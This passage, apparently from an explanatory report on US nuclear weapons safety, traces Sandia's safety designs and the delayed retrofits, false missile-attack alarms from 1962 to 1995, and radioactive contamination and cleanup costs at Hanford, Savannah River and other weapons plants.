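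By 1972 Sandia had developed a new safety system based on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Isolation means surrounding the firing components with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Current can pass through the barrier only by way of switches called strong links, which continue to block it in a severe accident. Incompatibility means that the strong links respond only to a signal that is very unlikely to occur by chance, such as a particular pattern of pulses, whereas the Goldsboro switch needed only 28 volts. Inoperability means that a part essential to firing, called a weak link, fails before the strong links do. In a fire, this would disable the weapon before the heat broke down the barrier.

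Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by impact or fire. These explosives would probably have prevented the spread of plutonium at Palomares. But they deliver less energy for their weight, a drawback in missile warheads, where weight and space are limited.

### The long delay in fixing old weapons

Walske's standards applied only to future weapons, so older bombs stayed on alert aircraft. Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. He read the accident reports available to him and later said they "scared the hell out of me". He wanted to retire the older bombs or give them the new safety system.

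The first opposition came from within Sandia. At a briefing in February 1974, two vice presidents argued that recommending changes would suggest that the laboratory had been imperfect. They also thought new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research.

That November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the concerns in a letter to General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the AEC. Fowler recommended retiring or modifying seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and replacing four others. Until then, he wanted to restrict alert operations with these weapons to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

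Stevens describes the response as mostly delay through requests for more studies. Graves and Donald Cotter, who had succeeded Walske at the Pentagon, visited Sandia to see the burned circuit boards. They reportedly reacted angrily, with comments that Stevens thought "defied reason". Stevens worked with Peurifoy and is not a neutral witness, but a later official review reached similar conclusions about the delay.

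Sandia designed the safety features, but it could not order changes to weapons that the armed forces already held. Peurifoy had more power over new weapons, because he could refuse to release designs that lacked the new safety system. By his account, the first bombs with the system entered service in 1976. The Air Force supported new safety devices as long as it did not have to modify its aircraft, give crews more to do or spend its own money.

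Modifying old bombs cost more, roughly $100,000 each by Peurifoy's estimate. White House budget officials put the cost for the two most widely used types of Air Force bomb at $360 million. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency warned that such work would probably leave less money for new weapons. By comparison, in 1979 the Air Force planned to spend at least $10 billion to equip B-52s with cruise missiles.

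Officials disagreed about how great the danger was. A joint review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict when some abnormal conditions would cause a nuclear explosion, or calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. Some senior officials thought improvements could be gradual because no such explosion had occurred. Later Sandia studies identified the B28 and B53 bombs and the warheads of two air-defense missiles as needing urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted the studies' recommendations in principle in 1979. Modification of the B28 began in 1984 but stopped a year later when funding ran out.

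On September 15, 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, one of two accidents involving older weapons that week. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore laboratory, later told senators that a different wind could have made the accident worse than Chernobyl.

Three days later, a worker servicing a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket from a wrench. It fell about 70 feet and punctured the missile, which leaked fuel into the silo and exploded hours later. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 other people and, according to NTI's *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, threw the nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards. Perrow would expect a small mishap to escalate like this in a tightly coupled system. The warhead did not explode, even though it was closely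 related to the B53 bomb on Sandia's urgent list.

By 1990 Sandia's engineers had briefed about 5,000 people, but the armed forces still kept old weapons on alert. The remaining concern was the W69 warhead on a short-range missile that B-52s carried. In 1988 a Department of Energy review panel led by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, found that attention to safety had "waned". Moe briefed military and civilian officials without much effect.

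The deadlock broke when outsiders became involved. Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989, and Glenn spoke to Energy Secretary James Watkins, who took the matter to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. The first result was another study. Congress held hearings in May 1990, and The Washington Post published the story. Cheney took the missiles off alert bombers in June and made the order permanent that December (National Security Archive, 2022).

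The House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to study the stockpile. In December 1990 the panel expressed concern that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade remained unattended". It recommended equipping the whole stockpile with the new electrical safety system and insensitive explosives. A congressional review the next year gave 12 of 30 weapon types a D for safety, its lowest grade.

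The opponents of retrofits were partly right, since new weapons had replaced most of the types in Fowler's letter by the late 1980s and none of the old ones had caused a nuclear explosion in the meantime. But the restrictions Cheney eventually placed on the W69 needed no new technology. Fowler had asked for similar ones 16 years earlier, and they would have reduced readiness but cost little money.

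Peurifoy wrote that by 2012 every weapon type in the arsenal met the 1968 standards for preventing accidental nuclear explosions. The Pentagon still had no numerical standard for accidents that scatter plutonium. Two submarine missile warheads, the W76 and W88, were designed with conventional high explosive.

### Six missing warheads

Better design cannot prevent people from losing track of a weapon. On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the Air Force planned to retire them. Six of the missiles still had nuclear warheads. Nobody carried out the required checks, despite several opportunities.

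The bomber sat unguarded overnight, flew about 1,500 miles and then stood unguarded for another nine hours before a maintenance crew at Barksdale noticed the warheads. For 36 hours, nobody in the Air Force knew they were missing. The flight created risks of theft and of a crash with nuclear weapons that the flight crew did not know were aboard, but it does not belong in a count of accidents like Goldsboro because the warheads had not caught fire or fallen. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, half of the Air Force's nuclear units had failed their safety and security inspections in 2003, despite advance notice. The Minot flight led to major changes in the service's leadership.

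### Why there has been no nuclear explosion

The Defense Department treats the record as evidence of good design. In its list of accidents, it notes that there has never been "even a partial inadvertent U.S. nuclear detonation", despite severe stresses on the weapons. Critics respond that the country was lucky. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepts that the record suggests a small risk, but argues that every further accident adds to the chance of a disaster.

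The evidence that design prevented nuclear detonations is strongest for one-point safety. Crashes repeatedly set off the high explosive in bombs with sealed pits, as at Palomares and Thule, and none produced a nuclear yield. The evidence is weaker for the older electrical systems. At Goldsboro, preventing a detonation depended on a switch of a type that had malfunctioned elsewhere, and Sandia's own tests showed that fire could make circuits behave unpredictably. At Grand Forks, the wind kept the fire away from the bombs, so the accident barely tested their safety systems.

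Changes in how the military handled its weapons also did much to reduce accidents. Thirty-one of the 32 official accidents happened by the end of 1968, the year airborne alert ended. Most of the arsenal did not have the new safety features until long after that. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the remaining bombers off alert and moved their weapons into storage, where they were no longer exposed to takeoff crashes or runway fires.

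## False warnings of nuclear attack

A false warning is a report of a nuclear attack that is not happening. In the accidents at Goldsboro and Grand Forks, an impact or a fire might have set off a bomb. A false warning causes no physical damage itself, but leaders who believe it might launch their own missiles in response. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that nobody can recall or destroy those missiles in flight.

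### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles when satellites and radars indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. It lets a government use missiles that the attack might otherwise destroy in their silos. A government can instead wait for the first explosions and fire while other warheads are still on their way, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Waiting removes most of the doubt about whether the attack is real, but a real attack would destroy weapons and might kill the people who could order their use.

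A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. American satellites of the 1970s could detect a missile's engine heat and give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A missile from a submarine near the coast might leave only a few minutes. Officers need some of that time to check the warning and reach the President. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide.

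By 1979 the US war plan included an option to launch quickly on electronic warning. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, objected that the warning systems were "just not good" enough, according to documents at the National Security Archive. At a 1999 press conference cited by the defense website Warrior Maven, White House official Bob Bell denied that the United States had ever had a launch-on-warning strategy. Both accounts can be right if the plan contained the option but no policy required a President to use it.

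*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Soviet radars would have detected incoming missiles too late to allow much time for a decision, and Soviet leaders expected enough of their own missiles to survive an attack.

### How American officers checked a warning

The American system used satellites to detect the heat of a rocket engine and then ground radars to track the missile itself, so a single natural event was unlikely to cause false readings in both. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent the results to the Strategic Air Command and to two Pentagon command centers. Some sensors also sent data directly to all four command posts.

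When warning data were ambiguous, officers held up to three levels of conference call. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater counted the calls held over 18 months.

| Conference | Who joined | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers and NORAD's commander | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
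| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | 0 |

One of the four threat assessments began around 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, after a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have brought him and the defense secretary into the call. The officers considered doing so, but no second radar confirmed the missile. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wrote that the call had made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

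### A simulated attack, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The attack was a simulation for testing NORAD's computers, and it had somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After a four-month inquiry, NORAD's commander wrote in a letter, now at the Archive, that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

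Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded a secret explanation from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter. According to Brown, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles, and they judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

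The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went on their highest alert and bombers prepared to take off, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's account is more credible because he was writing privately within two weeks of the event, but he also wanted to reassure the President. A later posting by the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the missiles appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the six minutes in Brown's account.

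The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by press reports that nobody had told top American leaders about it at the time. The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser who disliked the tone of the reply, wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had become complacent.

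To prevent a repeat, the Air Force built a separate test center for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

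At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD's screens were blank because they got their data by another route, so NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. About 12 minutes later, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that appeared to have already landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The bomber crews stood down after 33 minutes. The fault recurred on June 6 while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

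The error was apparent because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts had displays of different attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had "in no way" been close to starting a nuclear war. Starting the engines was a precaution to help the bombers survive, and senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before the bombers attacked anyone.

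In private, Brown was more worried. He told Carter that the failures had weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also feared that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

NORAD changed the format of the test messages, added checks for errors, and installed a display of everything it sent out. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. These repairs were sensible but late. Before June 1980 NORAD had kept no records of false data from its own equipment, though its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year. Naval Reactors, by contrast, was collecting reports of faults as minor as blown fuses. GAO (1985) found that false reports continued after NORAD's changes.

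### Petrov and the satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated a missile launch in the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the satellites' command center south of Moscow. Relations between the two countries were very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, and NATO was planning a large nuclear exercise.

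*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies a likely cause. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite lined up. High clouds probably reflected sunlight from above much of the atmosphere, and the computer misidentified the glare as rocket engines.

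Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but could not see any missiles in the satellite's images. Petrov also doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Ground radars showed no attack either, according to Russia Matters.

Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that an officer who followed procedures would have recommended launching Soviet missiles. Podvig disagrees, writing in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that at least three higher command centers would have assessed the alarm, and that the decision to act belonged to the highest of them, the General Staff.

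Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would have had to call the country's leaders, who could then issue a "preliminary command". The missile forces could not carry out a launch order in peacetime, and this command connected the communication lines needed to send one. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. According to Chatham House, Petrov's report may have prevented the preliminary command.

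Other alarms support Podvig's view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official. The system reported a Chinese missile attack to every higher command center, including the General Staff. A command center canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land, and nobody began the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 command centers of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert, but only one obeyed.

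Podvig's case is persuasive about the procedure, but he has almost no contemporary documents about the night itself. Accounts of what happened come mainly from Petrov's interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories. Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting, but because the archive is closed, this is weak evidence that it did not. His emphasis has also changed since 2000, when an article he co-wrote called the alarm "all but disastrous". He now thinks people somewhat exaggerate the danger.

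The Soviet Union later rewrote the software and apparently added a satellite that watched the missile fields from a different angle. A commission reported to the defense minister, but the incident stayed secret until the early 1990s. Petrov believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for the system's flaws.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site, and a Russian radar picked it up. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

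In the usual account, Russian forces went on full alert and President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase he would use to authorize a nuclear strike. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* calls this the only known activation of such a briefcase in response to a possible attack. Yeltsin and his advisers are supposed to have relaxed once they saw the rocket was heading away from Russia. Satellites also showed no launches from American missile fields.

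The story of the briefcase comes from Yeltsin, who told it the next day. Podvig reports that no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed it, and that there is some evidence that aides demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. If Yeltsin did use it, he could have sent only the preliminary command under the standard procedure, and there is no account of him sending it. Norway has since changed how it announces launches.

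### Warning failures in the Cuban missile crisis

All four of these alarms came in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt an attack. Sagan studied events in October 1962, when many people expected one.

Around midnight on October 25, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases. The military had linked the alarms because it expected saboteurs to strike before a Soviet attack. According to *Nuclear close calls*, faulty equipment at Volk Field in Wisconsin sounded the wrong alarm, a klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed fighters into the air. The klaxon signaled to pilots, in the middle of a crisis, that war might have begun.

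On October 28, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile from Cuba that would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. NORAD learned that the warning was false when the predicted explosion did not happen. The operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon. Overlapping radars that could have corrected them were not operating, and the facility that should have told them about the satellite had been given other work because of the crisis.

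### Were these nearly wars?

The physicist Forden claims in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that each side twice came close to launching missiles because of a false alarm. Contemporary documents suggest otherwise for the 1979 and 1980 alarms. Officers quickly found that the sensors contradicted the displays, and nobody convened the conference that would have included the President.

The most dramatic American story comes from a recollection published years later, in a 1996 memoir by the former White House aide Robert Gates. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, while NTI, a nuclear security organization, dates it to June 1980 and gives the first figure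 as 220. June seems more likely, because that alarm came at night and filled the screens with twos and zeros. Either way, if the story is true, a false warning came within a minute of reaching the President even though the command posts doubted it.

The sceptics' case depends on the checks being independent. In November 1961 the Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and a radar station in Greenland. The simultaneous failures looked like an attack, so it ordered its whole alert force to prepare for takeoff. In fact, one telephone switch had cut both connections. AT&T had assured the government that backup circuits existed, but there were none.

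Sagan adds that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 would have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. This worry was realistic, because in March 1980, 11 weeks before the chip failure of June 3, American sensors tracked four real Soviet training missiles, one of which briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. The sensors, which were blank on June 3, would have shown missiles if the chip had failed during the March launch.

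### Putting a number on the risk

Nobody can calculate a yearly risk of accidental war directly from these alarms. Four threat assessments in 18 months led to no launch, but so few cases cannot rule out a chance of launch as high as 53 percent per assessment. Counting all 147 conferences about possible threats lowers that limit to 2 percent per conference. The limit on the yearly risk stays at 86 percent, because the smaller chance applies to many more alarms. The whole record since 1949 lowers the yearly limit to 4 percent, which is still too loose to be of much use.

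Analysts therefore have to judge how reliable the checks are, and small changes in their assumptions greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose a mistaken launch requires three checks to fail, and each fails in one serious alarm out of 100. If the failures are independent, one serious alarm in a million leads to a launch. With serious alarms as frequent as in 1979 and 1980, that would mean an average of one launch every 375,000 years. If a crisis or a shared fault disables all three checks in one alarm out of 1,000, the average falls to one launch about every 375 years.

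Published judgments of the risk also differ widely. Forden counts four narrow escapes, the senators flatly deny the danger, and the Union of Concerned Scientists falls in between, calling the chance small but not zero. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision, but that was a target rather than a measurement, and it concerned a different kind of failure than a false warning.

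Past alarms may also be a poor guide to the present. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response when there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the underlying procedures have probably not changed. If they have, Russian leaders might no longer wait for explosions on their own territory before responding, as they did under the Soviet system's last check.

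## Contamination at Hanford, Savannah River and other US weapons plants

Most of the damage around American weapons plants came from work that went roughly as planned. Operators made plutonium, put the leftover liquid into tanks, ditches and rivers, and left later governments to deal with it, so most of the consequences come decades after the bombs were made. Hanford alone produced about 525 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste between 1944 and 1988, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026).

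### Hanford's tanks

Extracting plutonium at Hanford left acidic waste that would have eaten through carbon steel, and stainless steel was scarce during World War II. Operators therefore neutralized the waste with lye so they could store it in cheaper carbon steel tanks. The lye added to the volume and made metals settle out as sludge under layers of salt and liquid, which makes the waste harder to treat today.

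Between 1943 and 1964 the government built 149 single-shell waste tanks at Hanford, each with one steel liner inside a concrete shell. Engineers suspected a leak by 1956. The Department of Energy has since listed 67 of the tanks as known or suspected leakers and estimates that they lost about a million gallons. The largest leak, in 1973, released about 115,000 gallons into the soil over about seven weeks. Operators recorded the falling level in the tank throughout, but nobody acted on the readings.

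The government added 28 double-shell tanks at Hanford between 1968 and 1986. One leaked into the space between its walls, and the Department of Energy took it out of service. Crews are now moving waste from the old tanks into the other 27, which are running out of space, according to The Spokesman-Review. They finished emptying their 24th tank in the summer of 2026, according to Seattle DJC's *Hanford completes 24th tank waste retrieval* (2026). GAO estimates that 54 million gallons of waste remain in the tanks, while the department estimates 56 million.

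### The soil and the Columbia River

The tanks hold only about a tenth of the 525 million gallons of waste. Evaporators removed much of the water, but from the 1940s to the 1960s operators also drained more than 100 million gallons of tank waste into the ground to free up space. In the 1950s they added chemicals to make radioactive cesium settle out, then sent the remaining liquid to trenches and to cribs, buried structures that let liquid seep into the soil. Including cooling water and other lightly contaminated liquids, Hanford put about 450 billion gallons into the soil.

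The planners expected the soil to filter the waste, and it partly did. Most of the cesium and plutonium stuck to soil particles near the surface. Tritium (radioactive hydrogen), technetium-99 and nitrate move with water, and they reached the groundwater, which flows toward the Columbia River.

The river also received waste directly. Eight of the nine reactors pumped river water through the core once, held it in basins for a few hours and returned it to the river. Inside the reactor, minerals in the water absorbed neutrons and became radioactive. Most of the resulting isotopes decayed within days, but phosphorus-32 built up in fish, and zinc-65 reached shellfish on the Pacific coast. These releases were part of the design, and they largely stopped when the last of the eight reactors closed in 1971.

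### Iodine-131 and the Green Run

Iodine-131 caused the largest doses to Hanford's neighbors. It is a by-product of fission that escapes as a gas when workers dissolve fuel. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Iodine collects in the thyroid, a small gland in the neck, so a child's thyroid can receive a large dose while the rest of the body receives little.

Storing irradiated fuel before dissolving it is an effective way to reduce iodine-131 releases, because half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days. About one part in 13 is left after 30 days, and one part in 180 after 60 days. In 1945, Hanford sometimes dissolved fuel before the planned two months were up because the Army wanted plutonium. The plant's stacks had no equipment to trap iodine.

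In 1986, after pressure from local residents and journalists, the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of Hanford records. Scientists at Battelle, the company that ran the department's laboratory near Hanford, then reconstructed the doses under an outside steering panel. They estimated that Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 through 1972, more than 90 percent of it by the end of 1947. The Three Mile Island accident released about 15 curies of iodine-131. The middle estimate of the thyroid dose was about 2.35 gray for a young child who drank milk from a family cow at Ringold, a farming area across the river. That estimate was uncertain by roughly fourfold in either direction. The gray measures absorbed radiation, and for iodine-131 one gray to the thyroid equals one sievert.

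On the night of December 2, 1949, Hanford operators dissolved about a ton of fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the roughly three months that was normal by then, and bypassed the equipment that cleaned the exhaust. This was called the Green Run, after the "green", or barely cooled, fuel. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August, and the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting a plutonium plant from its emissions. A ton of fuel holds about 600 times as much iodine-131 at 16 days as at 90 days. The Green Run released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131, and poor weather kept much of it close to the ground.

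Nobody warned the people downwind of Hanford's 1949 Green Run test, and they did not learn of it until the government released documents in 1986. The test deliberately exposed the public to radiation and is the best-known event in Hanford's history. But it accounts for only about 1 percent of the iodine-131 the plant released, far less than ordinary production released in 1945.

### The thyroid study and its null result

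In 1988 Congress ordered a study of whether the iodine had caused thyroid disease. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle used birth records to choose 5,199 people born between 1940 and 1946 in seven counties of eastern Washington. They located 94 percent of them and gave about 3,440 people an ultrasound, blood tests and a physical examination by doctors who did not know anyone's dose. They then estimated each person's dose from where the person had lived and how much milk they had drunk. The average dose was 0.174 gray and the highest was about 2.8 gray.

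If Hanford's iodine had caused disease, people with higher doses should have had more of it. The researchers found no such pattern for thyroid cancer, benign nodules, an underactive thyroid or any other condition they checked. When they announced draft results in January 1999, many people who had grown up downwind and had thyroid disease refused to believe them. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the draft thought the study was well designed, but concluded that the researchers had overstated their ability to detect an effect and had presented the negative result too confidently. The final report, in 2002, kept the main finding.

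The dose estimates are the weakest part of the study. They relied on a computer model of weather and farming, and on what mothers remembered half a century later about the milk their children drank. For many participants no mother was available to interview, so the researchers assumed a typical diet. Random errors in these estimates put some low-dose people in the high-dose group and some high-dose people in the low-dose group, which makes any real trend look weaker.

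The study also found only 19 thyroid cancers. Elaine Ron and colleagues estimated in 1995 that one gray of X-rays in childhood adds 7.7 times the baseline risk. If iodine-131 is as harmful, radiation at the average dose would have caused about 11 of the 19 cancers, and a rise in risk with dose should have been visible. Alina Brenner and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2011, about 1.9 times the baseline per gray, among Ukrainians exposed as children to iodine from Chernobyl. At that rate Hanford would have caused about five of the 19, which the study could easily have missed. The null result is therefore good evidence against an epidemic but weak evidence against a modest number of extra cancers. The null result for benign nodules is stronger because the doctors found them in about 250 people.

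In 2005 a jury weighing the same evidence awarded more than $500,000 in total to two people with thyroid cancer who had sued DuPont and General Electric, and rejected most of the other claims in that trial. Because the government had promised during the war to cover the contractors' liability, taxpayers paid for the companies' defense and the awards.

### Savannah River

The Savannah River Site in South Carolina made about 36 metric tons of plutonium between 1953 and 1988. Its five reactors also made tritium, which increases the power of nuclear weapons. Tritium forms part of the water molecule, so filters cannot remove it. It escaped from the site's stacks and seeped from burial grounds and unlined basins into streams that feed the Savannah River. In December 1991 a leak at one reactor sent nearly 6,000 curies of tritium into the river, and water users downstream temporarily closed their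 intakes.

DuPont ran Savannah River until 1989 and had a good reputation for safety. In 1988 congressional investigators published an internal DuPont memo from 1985 that listed 30 significant reactor incidents since 1957. During a restart in 1960, one reactor's power rose much faster than the operating limits allowed. In 1970 a metal rod melted and contaminated a room, which took about three months to clean. Senior officials in Washington had not known about the incidents. DuPont answered that it had reported them to the government's office at the site. If so, the reports stopped one level below the officials who could have compared them with events elsewhere, whereas Naval Reactors would have sent its director a copy.

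None of the 30 incidents is known to have harmed the public, and they did much less environmental damage than the site's routine waste. But Savannah River has handled that waste better than Hanford. It began turning high-level waste into glass in 1996, 29 years before Hanford made any glass from its tank waste. According to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), one plant separates the dissolved salt waste into a small, highly radioactive stream and a large, weakly radioactive one. The small stream joins the tank sludge and becomes glass in steel canisters, while the large one becomes saltstone, a kind of cement that stays on site in concrete vaults.

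Savannah River has closed eight of its 51 waste tanks and still has about 34 million gallons of radioactive waste in the other 43. Canisters of waste that has been mixed into glass are in temporary storage because the country has no permanent repository for high-level waste.

Hanford had a harder problem because it had used several chemical processes over four decades, so its waste varies more from tank to tank. The Department of Energy also chose to turn both the more and the less radioactive waste into glass, partly because Washington State distrusted cement. GAO has argued for years that cement would be cheaper for some of the waste. A 2020 department study estimated that this could save up to $210 billion.

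### Rocky Flats, Fernald and Oak Ridge

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver shaped plutonium into bomb cores. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire in air, and on September 11, 1957, some ignited inside a sealed workstation. The fire spread to the filters meant to keep plutonium out of the exhaust, and plutonium escaped over the Denver area. Another fire, on May 11, 1969, destroyed much of a production line and came close to breaching the roof. Shielding that managers had installed to protect workers from radiation helped fuel it. Firefighters used water on both fires after other methods had failed, although water could have started a chain reaction.

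The second fire prompted independent chemists to test soil outside the plant, where they found plutonium. Most of it came from thousands of drums of contaminated oil that the plant had stored in an open field, not from either fire. The drums had rusted and leaked, and the wind had carried contaminated dust east. The FBI raided the plant in 1989 over suspected environmental crimes.

Fernald, a uranium metal processing plant near Cincinnati, released several hundred tons of uranium dust, and uranium got into wells outside the fence. Officials knew about three contaminated wells in 1981, but residents did not find out until 1984. In 1989 the government agreed to pay $78 million to settle a lawsuit by neighbors. Later research found that their largest radiation doses had come from radon, a radioactive gas leaking from two concrete silos of ore residue.

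At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, much of the harm is chemical. Workers there used mercury in the 1950s and early 1960s to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1983 the government disclosed that it could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of the metal. Some had flowed into a creek that runs through the town. Mercury does not decay, and officials told GAO that it remains one of their largest problems at Y-12. They expect a $224 million treatment plant for the contaminated water to cost at least $100 million more than planned and to be finished about two years late.

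### Sick workers

Workers had closer contact with these materials than the neighbors did. For decades the government helped its contractors fight the workers' claims. Congress reversed that policy in 2000 with the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act. In the Act, Congress found that the weapons program had put workers at risk without their knowledge or consent, partly out of fear of bad publicity and lawsuits. The Act pays $150,000 and medical costs for cancers linked to radiation and for lung disease caused by beryllium, a light metal used in weapons. Contractors' employees can receive up to $250,000 more for illness caused by toxic substances. By 2021, the compensation program had paid more than $20 billion.

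That total does not measure how much disease the plants caused. A worker with cancer qualifies if radiation was at least as likely as not to have caused it, which the government judges using the upper end (the 99th percentile) of the uncertainty range. Where records are too poor to estimate doses, it presumes that radiation caused any of 22 kinds of cancer. These rules are generous because the missing records are the employer's fault, but as a result many payments go to people who would have become ill anyway. David Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in the United States, Britain and France, including many from Hanford and Savannah River, and found that deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52 percent per gray. At the average dose of around 0.02 gray, that implies a rise of about 1 percent. The causal link is much clearer for chronic beryllium disease,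 which only beryllium causes.

A separate law, the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, covers uranium miners and people downwind of the Nevada bomb tests. It had paid about $2.6 billion when it lapsed in 2024. Congress revived and widened it in 2025 but did not add the people downwind of Hanford.

### The cleanup bill

The Department of Energy estimated its environmental liability, the cost of remaining cleanup and disposal, at $538.6 billion as of September 30, 2025. That was $5.9 billion less than a year earlier. The department did $8.8 billion of cleanup work, but its estimates for the remaining work rose by $2.9 billion. At $8.8 billion a year, and with no further increases in the estimates, the work would take another 61 years.

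Naval Reactors' liability for its four land sites was $6.5 billion, according to GAO, a little over 1 percent of the department's figure. The naval program makes no plutonium and has left far less waste of its own, although some of the cleanup cost in Idaho comes from processing its fuel.

GAO's list of the most expensive continuing work shows how much the estimates move.

| Work | Estimated cost | Expected end | Change since GAO's 2022 report |
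|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford tank waste | $177 billion | 2079 | Up $68 billion; 10 years later |
| Savannah River liquid waste | $30.3 billion | 2041 | Down $7.5 billion; 1 year later |
| Dismantling the Paducah uranium plant, Kentucky | $24 billion | 2070 | Up $3 billion; no delay |
| Hanford's central plateau | $14.6 billion | 2126 | Up $0.3 billion; 36 years later |
| Dismantling the Portsmouth uranium plant, Ohio | $9.8 billion | 2043 | Up $2.7 billion; no delay |
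| Los Alamos soil and water | $5.3 billion | 2044 | Up $1.8 billion; 13 years later |

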